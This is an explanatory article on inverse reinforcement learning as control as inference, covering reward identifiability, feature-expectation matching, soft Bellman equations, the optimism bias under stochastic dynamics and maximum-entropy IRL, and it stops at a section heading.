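# Inverse reinforcement learning through control as inference: recovering rewards from near-optimal behaviour

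## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a numerical score for each thing the agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. Researchers have used it to teach robots from human examples, to predict the routes of taxi drivers and to model the choices of people and animals. A popular family of methods uses control as inference, which treats acting well as a probability model in which better behaviour is exponentially more likely, and finds the reward by fitting that model to data. The need for such a model is clearest in the older version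 of the problem, where the agent makes no mistakes.

### States, rewards and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a cyclist at a junction on the way home can take a busy main road and arrive in one step, or a quiet lane and arrive in two. The states are the junction, the lane and home, and the actions at the junction are "road" and "lane".

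The reward r(s,a) is the score for taking action a in state s. If the cyclist gets 10 points for reaching home and loses 2 for riding in traffic, taking the road scores 8. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance 0.9 for the lane and 0.1 for the road. A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions from start to end, such as a single ride home by the lane. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a cyclist who gets home one step later gets 9 points instead of 10.

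A value function adds all this up. V^π(s) is the expected discounted total of reward from state s onwards under policy π, and Q^π(s,a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V^π(s').

At the junction, taking the road has a Q-value of 8, and taking the lane has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the cyclist chooses by tossing a coin, the junction has a value of 8.5. The optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward (return), always takes the lane. A finite problem of this kind always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it assigns a single action to each state.

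We also need two quantities from information theory. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how random a choice is. It is zero for the cyclist who always takes the lane and log 2 (about 0.69) for the coin-tosser. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how badly a model q predicts choices that follow p. If the cyclist takes the lane 90 per cent of the time and a model predicts 50 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when p and q are equal, and infinite when q gives probability zero to a choice that is sometimes made.

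### The inverse problem, and why anyone wants the reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utility functions from observed choices. Stuart Russell gave the problem its present name and form in 1998. His observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, and must find the reward that the agent is optimising (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*). Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem for MDPs. Their observer knows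 everything about the MDP except the reward, and sees either the whole policy of the demonstrator (the person or agent under observation) or a finite set of trajectories. The recorded behaviour is called the demonstrations. The usual formal definition fixes a single environment instead of including Russell's variety of circumstances, which makes the reward harder to identify.

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. One was scientific, to find out what a natural system optimises. A McGill University (2024) lecture gives foraging bees and singing birds as examples. The other was apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill from an expert. For this second use, copying the expert's policy without inferring a reward sometimes works just as well. Osa and colleagues describe ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to map camera images directly to steering commands and drove a vehicle across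 North America. But demonstrations give a copied policy no guidance in states the expert never visited, and a learner that makes small errors soon reaches such states.

Driving also shows why the designer can't simply write the reward by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a driver trades off (following distance, speed, pedestrians, lane changes) and admit that they could not confidently state the weights, even though they were competent drivers. Replaying an expert's route would not help either, because the traffic is different each time. They describe the field of reinforcement learning as presupposing that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

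The main argument for learning a reward rather than a policy is that a reward transfers better to new environments. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) relate Russell's point that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays as good as before. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that could plan its footsteps on new kinds of terrain using a reward over terrain features, which its makers had learned from demonstrations. Cao and colleagues make the same case from economics, citing Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances do. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment therefore requires the actual reward, which may differ from one that merely reproduces current behaviour.

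### What an optimal demonstrator leaves open

Many rewards are consistent with the observed behaviour. For example, if every action in every state earns the same reward k, then in a process that runs forever every policy earns k + γk + γ²k + …, or k/(1 − γ). Every policy is then optimal, including the observed one, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour.

The cyclist example shows that this is not an isolated case that can simply be excluded. Suppose an observer sees the cyclist always take the lane and knows the map and the discount factor, but not the value of getting home, h, or the cost of traffic, c. The lane is worth 0.9h and the road h − c, so the observer can infer only that 0.9h ≥ h − c, or c ≥ 0.1h. The true values, h = 10 and c = 2, satisfy this, but so do h = 0 and c = 0, for a cyclist who cares about nothing, and h = −10 and c = 0, for a cyclist who doesn't mind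 traffic but takes the lane to delay getting home. If the city then closes the main road to cars, removing the traffic cost, the first cyclist switches to the road, which is worth 10 against the lane's 9, while the third stays on the lane. Watching the cyclist take the lane on more evenings before the closure would not have distinguished between them.

The general case has the same shape. Ng and Russell considered rewards that depend on the state alone, so that the immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent takes and cancels from the comparison. What remains, as Oh derives it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, is a condition on where the actions lead. If a₁ is the action the demonstrator takes in state s, then for every other action a

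Σ_s' P(s'|s,a₁) V^π(s') ≥ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V^π(s').

For a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards, so the conditions for the policy to be optimal are linear inequalities in the unknown reward, one for each state and each rejected action. The solutions form a cone with the zero reward at its tip, since any positive multiple of a solution and the sum of any two solutions are also solutions. Each inequality requires the chosen action to be at least as good as the rejected one, but doesn't determine how much better it is.

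Some differences between rewards that fit the same behaviour are harmless. Rescaling the reward never changes which policies are optimal, and neither does potential shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of the state. Other differences do matter, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that these may appear only in states the demonstrations never reach. Cao and colleagues mention a reward that is positive for whatever the demonstrator did and zero for anything else. It fits the demonstrations perfectly, but it only restates the policy as a reward, so it provides none of the hoped-for transfer.

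Ng and Russell addressed this with a tie-breaking rule that chooses, from all the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Linear programming can find this reward efficiently. Since doubling a reward doubles the margin, the program needs a cap on the size of the rewards. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, describes the program with this cap and a penalty that favours rewards equal to zero in most places. The rule excludes the constant reward but may not find the true one. In the cyclist example, with h and c both limited to between −10 and 10, the lane's lead over the road is c − 0.1h, which is largest at c = 10 and h = −10. These values describe a cyclist who strongly dislikes both traffic and home. A moderate penalty on size brings h to zero and leaves c at 10, which is still far from the truth. Nothing in the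 demonstrations favours either answer, and Ng and Russell presented the rule as a heuristic.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to succeed at apprenticeship without settling the question. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ lists measurable facts about the situation (a collision, the lane the car is in) and w holds the unknown weights. The expected return of a policy then splits into two parts:

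E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t)] = w · E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t,a_t)] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, gives the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. It does not depend on the reward weights w. If a learner's policy has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator's, the two policies have the same expected return for any w. If the two vectors are within ε of each other and w has length at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε.

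For the cyclist, the features are "arrives home" and "rides in traffic", with weights h and −c. Always taking the road gives feature expectations of (1, 1), and always taking the lane gives (0.9, 0). A learner that matches (0.9, 0) gets the same expected reward as the lane-taker under the lane-taker's own reward function, even if it never learns whether h is positive or negative.

Their algorithm alternates between choosing a reward and computing the optimal policy for it. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. If that margin is below ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It then mixes the collected policies, picking one at random at the start of each run, so that the mixture's feature expectations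 come within ε of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds that depends on the number of features k, on γ and on ε, but not on the number of states. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations, which is also independent of the number of states.

In a test on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where three moves in ten did not go as intended, the method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Copying the expert's action in each cell required far more. The comparison somewhat favoured the method, because its features were the same 64 regions that defined the true reward. The second test was a simulated motorway. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left) and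 "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and a person then inspected the resulting policies and chose one. Each chosen policy drove recognisably in the demonstrated style.

The recovered weights only partly match how the demonstrator meant to drive. The weight on collisions was sensible, at −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. But the nice driver's weights for the left and middle lanes were practically equal, at 0.0077 and 0.0078, although the demonstrator had set out to prefer the middle. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, only about the performance of the policy.

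Matching feature expectations does not identify the reward, because many weights can make the same expectations optimal (for the lane-taker, any with c ≥ 0.1h), and zero weights make every policy optimal. Many policies can also share the same expectations. If there were a second quiet lane of the same length, the two features could not distinguish a cyclist who always takes the north lane from one who always takes the south lane or one who alternates. If the demonstrator cares about something missing from the features, such as a dog on the south lane, equal counts no longer guarantee equal returns. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the environment in which the counts were taken. Feature matching produces a good apprentice, but it does not help someone who wants a reward they can use in another environment.

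### One imperfect ride

So far the cyclist who takes the lane has made no mistakes, but real demonstrators do. Abbeel and Ng required only that their demonstrator be trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding". Suppose that the cyclist takes the lane on 99 evenings and the road on the hundredth. Feature matching can reproduce this behaviour by mixing the policies "always lane" and "always road" in a ratio of 99 to 1. But the first policy is optimal only if c ≥ 0.1h and the second only if c ≤ 0.1h, so unless c = 0.1h, the mixture combines policies for two cyclists with different preferences.

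Exact optimality does worse as a statistical model. The probability of a set of demonstrations is a product with one factor for each choice. If c > 0.1h, an optimal cyclist takes the road with probability zero, so a single ride on it makes the whole product zero, however many evenings the cyclist takes the lane. If c < 0.1h, the other 99 evenings make the product zero, because an optimal cyclist would never take the lane. The only rewards that give the demonstrations a nonzero probability have c exactly equal to 0.1h, where the two routes tie. These include the reward of zero for everything. Every way of dividing the evenings is optimal in a tie, so these rewards don't predict the 99-to-1 split, and the model can fit the evidence only by treating a cyclist who strongly prefers the lane as indifferent.

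One could instead relax the inequalities. Parr describes versions of Ng and Russell's program that use soft penalties, so a reward can violate some of the conditions without being ruled out. The program can then still be solved, but the penalties are not probabilities and don't specify how often a demonstrator with a given reward should be expected to err.

Solving the problem requires a model of the demonstrator's errors. The model should give every action some probability, so that no single mistake can rule out a reward. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people, who often act suboptimally in complex tasks. The model should also make mistakes rarer the more value they lose, as the softmax rule does by making an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under such a rule, a cyclist who takes the road one evening in a hundred must lose more by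 it than one who takes it forty evenings in a hundred. The observer can therefore begin to estimate the size of a preference, whereas an optimal demonstrator would have revealed only its direction.

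## Treating good action as a probability model

The softmax rule turns action values into probabilities but doesn't specify which values to use. The lane's value to the cyclist at the junction depends on what the cyclist does further along, and a cyclist who errs at one junction will presumably err at the next. Control as inference derives both the rule and the values from one probability model of whole trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account. This approach suits inverse reinforcement learning because planning for a known reward and recovering an unknown one become two questions about the same model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

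### The optimality variable

Take a task that lasts T steps. The transition probabilities contain no information about which trajectories are good. Levine therefore adds an artificial yes-or-no variable O_t to each step, the optimality variable, where O_t = 1 means that the step was optimal. Its probability depends on the reward:

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t,a_t)/λ).

The temperature λ is a positive number that sets how strongly reward affects the probability that a step counts as optimal. Losing one point of reward divides that probability by about 2.7 at λ = 1 and by about 7.4 at λ = 0.5.

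Nobody ever observes these variables. The derivation supposes that all of them came out "yes" and asks which trajectory τ the agent then probably took. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(τ | O_1:T = 1) ∝ [P(s_1) Π_t P(s_t+1|s_t,a_t)] · exp(Σ_t r(s_t,a_t)/λ).

The bracket is the probability that the environment produces these states in response to these actions. The exponential gives more weight to trajectories with a higher total reward. Levine concedes that the exponential may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice", but it conveniently turns the sum of rewards along a trajectory into a product, which is how probabilities combine.

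In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, the bracket is the same for every feasible trajectory, so only total reward affects their relative probabilities. The cyclist's lane is worth 9 and the road 8, so at λ = 1 the probability of the lane is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁸), or 73 per cent. At λ = 0.5 it is 88 per cent, and it approaches certainty as λ approaches zero. We can also infer rewards from choices. A cyclist who takes the lane on 99 evenings in 100 must value it above the road by λ log 99, or 4.6λ. The denominator e⁹ + e⁸ is the partition function Z, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all possible trajectories, and dividing by it turns each exponentiated reward into a probability. The sum has only two terms here, but it would have 10²⁰ for a task with ten actions at each of twenty steps.

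There is a technical snag in the definition. A probability cannot exceed one, so exp(r/λ) is a probability only if no reward is positive. The cyclist's 10 points for getting home would give a "probability" of about 22,000 at λ = 1. One remedy is to subtract the largest possible reward from every step, as *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) does with a constant of this kind. Since every trajectory has T steps, this lowers all the totals equally and leaves the posterior unchanged. (For the cyclist, the subtraction has to continue after the arrival home, or it would penalise the longer route.)

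The other remedy is to stop treating exp(r/λ) as a probability and attach it to each step as an unnormalised factor, a positive weight of any size. Dividing by the partition function at the end turns the weights into probabilities. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses a logistic function of the reward instead, which keeps the probability between zero and one, but still describes the exponential version as "harmless for the inference itself". Levine points out that the optimality variables can be deleted once the weights attach directly to states and actions. These variables are a bookkeeping device, and the model doesn't require a demonstrator to have anything like them in mind.

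### Working backwards from the last step

The posterior assigns a probability to each whole trajectory, but a policy needs a probability for each action in each state. The Markov property lets us compute these action probabilities by working backward from the last step. This takes far less computation than summing over the trajectories that pass through each state, which would be infeasible in a large problem.

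Let β_t(s,a) be the probability that every step from t to the end is optimal, given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Let β_t(s) be the same quantity before the agent has chosen an action. These are the backward messages, a standard tool for models of sequences. At the last step β_T(s,a) is just exp(r(s,a)/λ). For earlier steps,

β_t(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/λ) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) β_t+1(s')

β_t(s) = Σ_a β_t(s,a).

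The second line omits the constant prior probability of each action, which cancels later. Bayes' rule then gives the policy as a ratio of two messages, π(a|s) = β_t(s,a)/β_t(s). The policy doesn't depend on whether earlier steps were optimal, because the current state contains everything relevant about the past.

The messages look more familiar as logarithms. If Q(s,a) = λ log β(s,a) and V(s) = λ log β(s), dropping the time index, then the second line becomes

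V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

and the policy becomes π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). This is the softmax rule, now with definite values in it. V is a soft value because the log-sum-exp behaves like a maximum with its corners rounded off. At the junction the ordinary maximum is 9, and the soft value is 9.31 at λ = 1 and 9.001 at λ = 0.2. With n actions to choose from, the soft value exceeds the maximum by at most λ log n.

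The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. At λ = 1 it is −0.31 for the lane and −1.31 for the road, and exponentiating these recovers the probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. In a deterministic environment, the first line of the recursion simplifies to Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), which is the usual equation for the value of an action, with a soft value in place of the ordinary one.

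### Reward plus entropy

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, and a policy that takes the worse route 27 per cent of the time clearly doesn't. To find out what it does maximise, Levine compares the trajectories that a policy π produces, with distribution q, to the posterior p. In a deterministic environment the KL divergence between them works out as

λ KL(q‖p) = λ log Z − E_q[Σ_t (r(s_t,a_t) − λ log π(a_t|s_t))].

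Because the first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, minimising the divergence means maximising the expectation. The expected value of −log π(a|s) is the entropy of the action choice, so the policy closest to the posterior maximises expected total reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Exact inference brings the divergence to zero, and its policy therefore reaches the maximum, which is λ log Z.

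The cyclist example confirms this. At λ = 1, taking the lane 73 per cent of the time gives 8.73 in expected reward and 0.58 in entropy, for a total of 9.31, compared with 9 for always taking the lane and 9.19 for tossing a coin. As λ shrinks, the entropy counts for less, and in the limit only the reward remains. A policy that maximises this combined objective is called soft-optimal. This definition leaves open whether the entropy term represents mistakes, a taste for variety or just the observer's ignorance.

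The bonus applies at every step, so a soft-optimal agent also prefers states that offer many good options. Levine contrasts this with a common heuristic in reinforcement learning that randomises the agent's choice in the states it visits but doesn't steer it towards states with more choice. Even duplicate options raise a state's soft value. If the city opened a second quiet lane identical to the first, the soft value of the junction would rise from 9.31 to 9.86 and the share of quiet rides from 73 to 84 per cent.

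### Luck and the optimistic backup

All of this changes when an action can have several outcomes. The logarithm of the message recursion is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + λ log Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')/λ).

This equation averages the exponentials of the possible next states' values, where a sensible planner would average the values themselves. As a result, the largest values dominate the average.

Suppose λ = 1 and an agent has two actions, neither with an immediate reward. The safe action leads to a state of value 0. The gamble leads to a state of value 10 with probability 0.01 and to a state of value −5 otherwise. The expected value of the gamble is 0.1 − 4.95 = −4.85, but exact inference gives it a score of log(0.01e¹⁰ + 0.99e⁻⁵), or about 5.39. The resulting policy gambles 99.5 per cent of the time and would lose an average of 4.83 points a turn.

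This calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to the wrong question. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities throughout the model, including those of chance outcomes. Given that the agent gambled and that all went well, the probability that the gamble paid off is 99.997 per cent, up from 1 per cent. Similarly, most people who become millionaires overnight may have bought a lottery ticket, but that isn't a reason to buy one. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the posterior as biased towards trajectories that reached the goal by chance, however little the agent contributed.

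Levine interprets the result as the plan of an agent that believes it can influence its luck, at a price. The interpretation is exact, because

λ log Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')/λ) = max over p̃ of { Σ_s' p̃(s') V(s') − λ KL(p̃‖P(·|s,a)) }.

On the right, the agent chooses the outcome probabilities p̃ freely but incurs a penalty for their distance from the true ones. In the gamble, it makes the win almost certain, for a value of almost exactly 10, and the penalty is about log 100, or 4.6, which leaves 5.39. Changing the losing outcome from −5 to minus a million would alter this score only in the fifth significant figure.

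A low temperature makes the problem worse. The gamble scores −4.66 at λ = 10, 5.39 at λ = 1 and 9.54 at λ = 0.1. Lowering λ recovers ordinary optimal behaviour in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one it produces an agent that plans for the best case. The optimistic recursion also weakens discounting, which Levine treats as a chance of 1 − γ that the task ends at each step. That small chance barely lowers the value under this recursion, so the cyclist's lane would be worth 9.89 instead of 9.

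The same error affects the inverse problem. Suppose a demonstrator understands the odds, values the three outcomes at 0, 10 and −5, and takes the gamble 0.8 per cent of the time. An observer knows the odds and the values 0 and −5, but not the value of the prize. If the observer models the demonstrator with exact inference, they must give the gamble a score of −4.85 to explain why the demonstrator so rarely takes it. Only a prize value of −2.2 produces that score, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator dislikes the outcome they value most.

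### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair uses variational inference, which approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Here every member of the family has the true transition probabilities built in:

q(τ) = P(s_1) Π_t P(s_t+1|s_t,a_t) π(a_t|s_t).

Only the policy π can vary. This is structured variational inference because the variational family preserves part of the original model's structure. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) explains the constraint as the agent's belief that it can control the dynamics only through its actions.

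To find the best member of the family, start with the log-probability that every step is optimal and rewrite it as an average over q. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log p(O_1:T = 1) = log E_q[p(τ, O_1:T = 1)/q(τ)] ≥ E_q[log p(τ, O_1:T = 1) − log q(τ)].

The transition probabilities appear in both terms on the right and cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains after multiplying by λ is

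E_q[Σ_t (r(s_t,a_t) − λ log π(a_t|s_t))].

This is the evidence lower bound. As in the deterministic case, the objective is expected reward plus λ times entropy, but the expectation is now over outcomes drawn from the environment's true dynamics.

The bound can be maximised one step at a time, from the end. Suppose that the soft values V(s') of the next states are already known. The agent in state s then wants the policy that maximises Σ_a π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)], where Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. With V(s) defined as the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, as before, this sum equals

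V(s) − λ KL(π(·|s) ‖ exp((Q(s,·) − V(s))/λ)).

The best policy brings the divergence down to zero, its lowest possible value, by making the two arguments equal. The value it achieves is then V(s), which feeds into the step before. With a discount factor included, the full solution is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations. They keep the log-sum-exp over the agent's own choices but take a plain average over chance outcomes. The gamble now scores −4.85, and the agent takes it 0.8 per cent of the time. An observer who fits this version to the reluctant demonstrator's choices recovers the correct value of 10 for the prize. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data, because the prize is so unlikely that its value barely affects the choice. If the demonstrator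 gambled in exactly 1 per cent of the observed cases, the observer would estimate the prize at about 35.

Unusually for variational inference, a close approximation would be a bad sign here. In the gamble, the left side of the bound is 5.40 and the best value on the right is 0.008. A gap that large would normally mean that the variational family was too simple. Here it measures the luck that the agent is no longer allowed to count on, and a richer family that closed the gap would bring the flaw back. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* works out one such case, in which a looser factorisation makes the fitted dynamics tilt towards high-value states.

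A model can fix the dynamics without softening the choice of actions. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, start from a similar model with fixed dynamics but allow only deterministic policies. If all actions are equally likely under the prior, minimising the divergence is then equivalent to ordinary optimal control, with no entropy bonus. Allowing random policies brings back the softmax. Rawlik et al. also prove that repeating the calculation, each time with the last policy as the new prior over actions, never increases the expected cost.

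### How much of this is inference

The claim that acting well is probabilistic inference is exactly true in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, holding the dynamics fixed weakens the claim. As *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) observes, this turns the inference problem into a regularised control problem, which standard control methods then solve. Levine admits that the step is "a bit unsatisfying" for anyone who wanted everything to follow from conditioning.

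Other researchers have looked for a form of inference that fits planning better. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) compares planning with the standard kinds of inference and finds that random dynamics make them differ. For example, finding the most probable sequence of actions, averaging over the states, gives a good plan in a deterministic environment, but in a random one it gives a plan that cannot react to events. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the optimality variables and assigns each complete policy a probability based on its expected return. This avoids the optimism from the start. In the one-step gamble, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of expected return, it gives the same 0.8 per cent as the soft Bellman equations. In longer problems the two can differ, because counting complete policies gives an action no extra weight for leading to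 many good options.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object to words like "posterior" and "optimality", which wrongly suggest that π(a|s) is the agent's degree of belief that a is the best action. They show this with an agent that has to learn its environment. One action is known to give a reward of 1, many others give slightly less, and one mystery action gives either 2 every time or −2 every time. An agent with more than a few turns left should try the mystery action once, because a single trial reveals its reward. But if the two possibilities are equally likely, its expected reward is 0, so a softmax over 100 actions at λ = 1 selects it about once in 270 turns.

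The derivation assumes that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and its own rewards, which limits whose behaviour the model can describe in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer who applied it to an agent still learning about its environment would mistake exploratory actions for signs of what the agent prefers.

### Earlier routes to the same equations

The idea is much older than Levine's synthesis. Rudolf Kalman showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the state of a noisy linear system also solves a control problem with quadratic costs. Rawlik and colleagues trace the practice of replacing a utility with a yes-or-no variable through several decades of decision theory, citing work as early as von Neumann and Morgenstern's in 1947. In the 2000s Hagai Attias, and then Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey, treated planning as inference in models of sequences.

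A parallel line of work found problems for which the optimistic recursion is correct. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, considers a controller that can actually change the transition probabilities, and that incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. The exponential of the negative cost-to-go then satisfies a linear equation, which is far easier to solve than the usual equation containing a maximum or minimum. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) explain in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that noise and control must be interchangeable, meaning that whatever the controller can achieve could also have happened by chance. For this class of problems, they also reduce the inverse problem, inferring the cost from observed behaviour, to a convex optimisation that doesn't require solving the control problem first.

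Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, reached a similar result for continuous motion by summing over all possible paths, with the noise acting as the temperature. In one example, a particle drifts towards a wall with two slits. When the wall is far off, the best policy steers between the slits and lets the noise carry the particle part of the way towards one. It commits to a slit only when little time remains. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, later wrote the whole control cost as a KL divergence. Their method applies to a narrower range of costs than Toussaint and Storkey's, but it finds the solution in one backward pass, while Toussaint and Storkey's alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

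Rawlik and colleagues dispute a claim by Kappen and colleagues about which problems the method solves. Their counterexample is a simple discrete-time system, of the kind the claim covers, in which random noise moves the state and a controller can shift the state but cannot reduce the noise. When the penalty for straying is large enough, the formula for "optimal" behaviour gives the state less variance than the noise alone would produce. The method implicitly assumes that some policy can always produce the behaviour the formula describes, but here no policy can. As in the gamble, the method treats favourable randomness as if the controller had caused it, this time with a continuous state.

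Brian Ziebart started from the inverse problem of learning rewards from demonstrations. His 2010 version has no optimality variables and attaches the exponentiated rewards directly to states and actions. To handle random state transitions, he maximised causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent knew when choosing it. Levine shows that this is equivalent to the variational version with fixed dynamics, so the soft Bellman equations also follow from maximising causal entropy.

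## Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

Recovering a reward uses the same probability model as planning. In Levine's version of planning, the agent knows the reward, supposes that every optimality variable is "yes", and infers the trajectory. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer has the trajectories and looks for the reward that makes them most probable. The observer also supposes that every optimality variable is "yes", which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator was trying to do well. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which economists have used to fit closely related models of choice since at least the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

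### Demonstrated minus expected features

Suppose first that the environment is deterministic, that every trajectory starts in the same state, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a). Let f(τ) be the feature counts of a trajectory, meaning the sum of φ over its steps. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the model of the previous section becomes

p(τ|w) = exp(w·f(τ))/Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_τ' exp(w·f(τ')).

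Setting λ to 1 loses nothing here, because the probabilities depend only on the ratio w/λ. If f_D is the average of the demonstrations' feature counts, their average log-likelihood is

L(w) = w·f_D − log Z(w).

The first term grows with the reward of the demonstrated trajectories. The second grows with the reward of all trajectories, so the observer can't improve the fit by raising every reward together. The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ_τ p(τ|w) f(τ), which is the feature count that the model expects, E_w[f]. The gradient is therefore

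∇L(w) = f_D − E_w[f].

The weight on parks should go up if the demonstrators pass through parks more often than the model predicts, and down if they do so less often. At the best fit, they pass through parks as often as the model predicts.

For example, suppose two routes home differ only in that one goes through a park. The single feature is 1 for the park route and 0 for the other. Over 100 evenings a cyclist takes the park route 80 times, so f_D = 0.8. The model gives the park route a probability of e^w/(e^w + 1). At w = 0 this is 0.5, and the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A gradient step of size 1 moves the weight to 0.3, where the model predicts the park route 57 per cent of the time and the gradient is 0.23. The steps keep shrinking as w approaches ln 4 ≈ 1.386, where the predicted probability is 0.8.

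The 20 evenings on the other route determine how large the weight is. Under exact optimality, a few such evenings were enough to rule out every reward that favoured the park. Here they lead to an estimated preference for the park of 1.386 units of reward, with a standard error of about 0.25. If the cyclist had taken the park route all 100 times, the gradient 1 − e^w/(e^w + 1) would stay positive at every weight, and w would grow without limit. The usual remedy is to let the model's expected feature counts differ from the observed ones by a small tolerance, which is equivalent to penalising the weights' absolute values. With a tolerance of 0.05, the perfectly consistent cyclist gets a weight of ln 19, or 2.94.

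L(w) is concave, because its matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts. Gradient ascent therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

### The algorithm

Listing the trajectories is easy with two routes and hopeless on a real road network. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the list by computing the expected counts with two sweeps over the states. In a deterministic environment their method is the following loop, which starts from arbitrary weights:

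1. **Backward pass.** Starting at the last step, compute Q, V and the policy π for the current weights from the soft Bellman equations.
2. **Forward pass.** Starting from the initial state, compute how often that policy visits each state. If D_t(s) is the probability of being in s at step t, then D_t+1(s') = Σ_s,a D_t(s) π(a|s) P(s'|s,a). Multiplying D_t(s) by π(a|s) and adding over the steps gives the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state-action pair. The expected feature counts are the features weighted by these frequencies.
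3. **Weight update.** Replace w with w + α(f_D − E_w[f]), where α is a small step size, and repeat until the counts agree.

With a discount factor γ, step t has weight γ^t in both sets of feature counts. Gleave and Toyer show that this corresponds to weighting the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t.

The loop also works when the reward is a neural network or another non-linear function of its parameters. The observer then averages the gradient of the reward, instead of the features, over the demonstrations and over the policy's own visits. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification described below no longer applies to such a reward, although the method still seems to work well in practice. The likelihood is also generally no longer guaranteed to have a single peak.

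The backward pass takes the most computation because it solves a complete planning problem, and the loop repeats it after every change to the weights. Much of the later work on inverse reinforcement learning tries to avoid this computation, in some cases by sampling trajectories.

### The same method from feature matching

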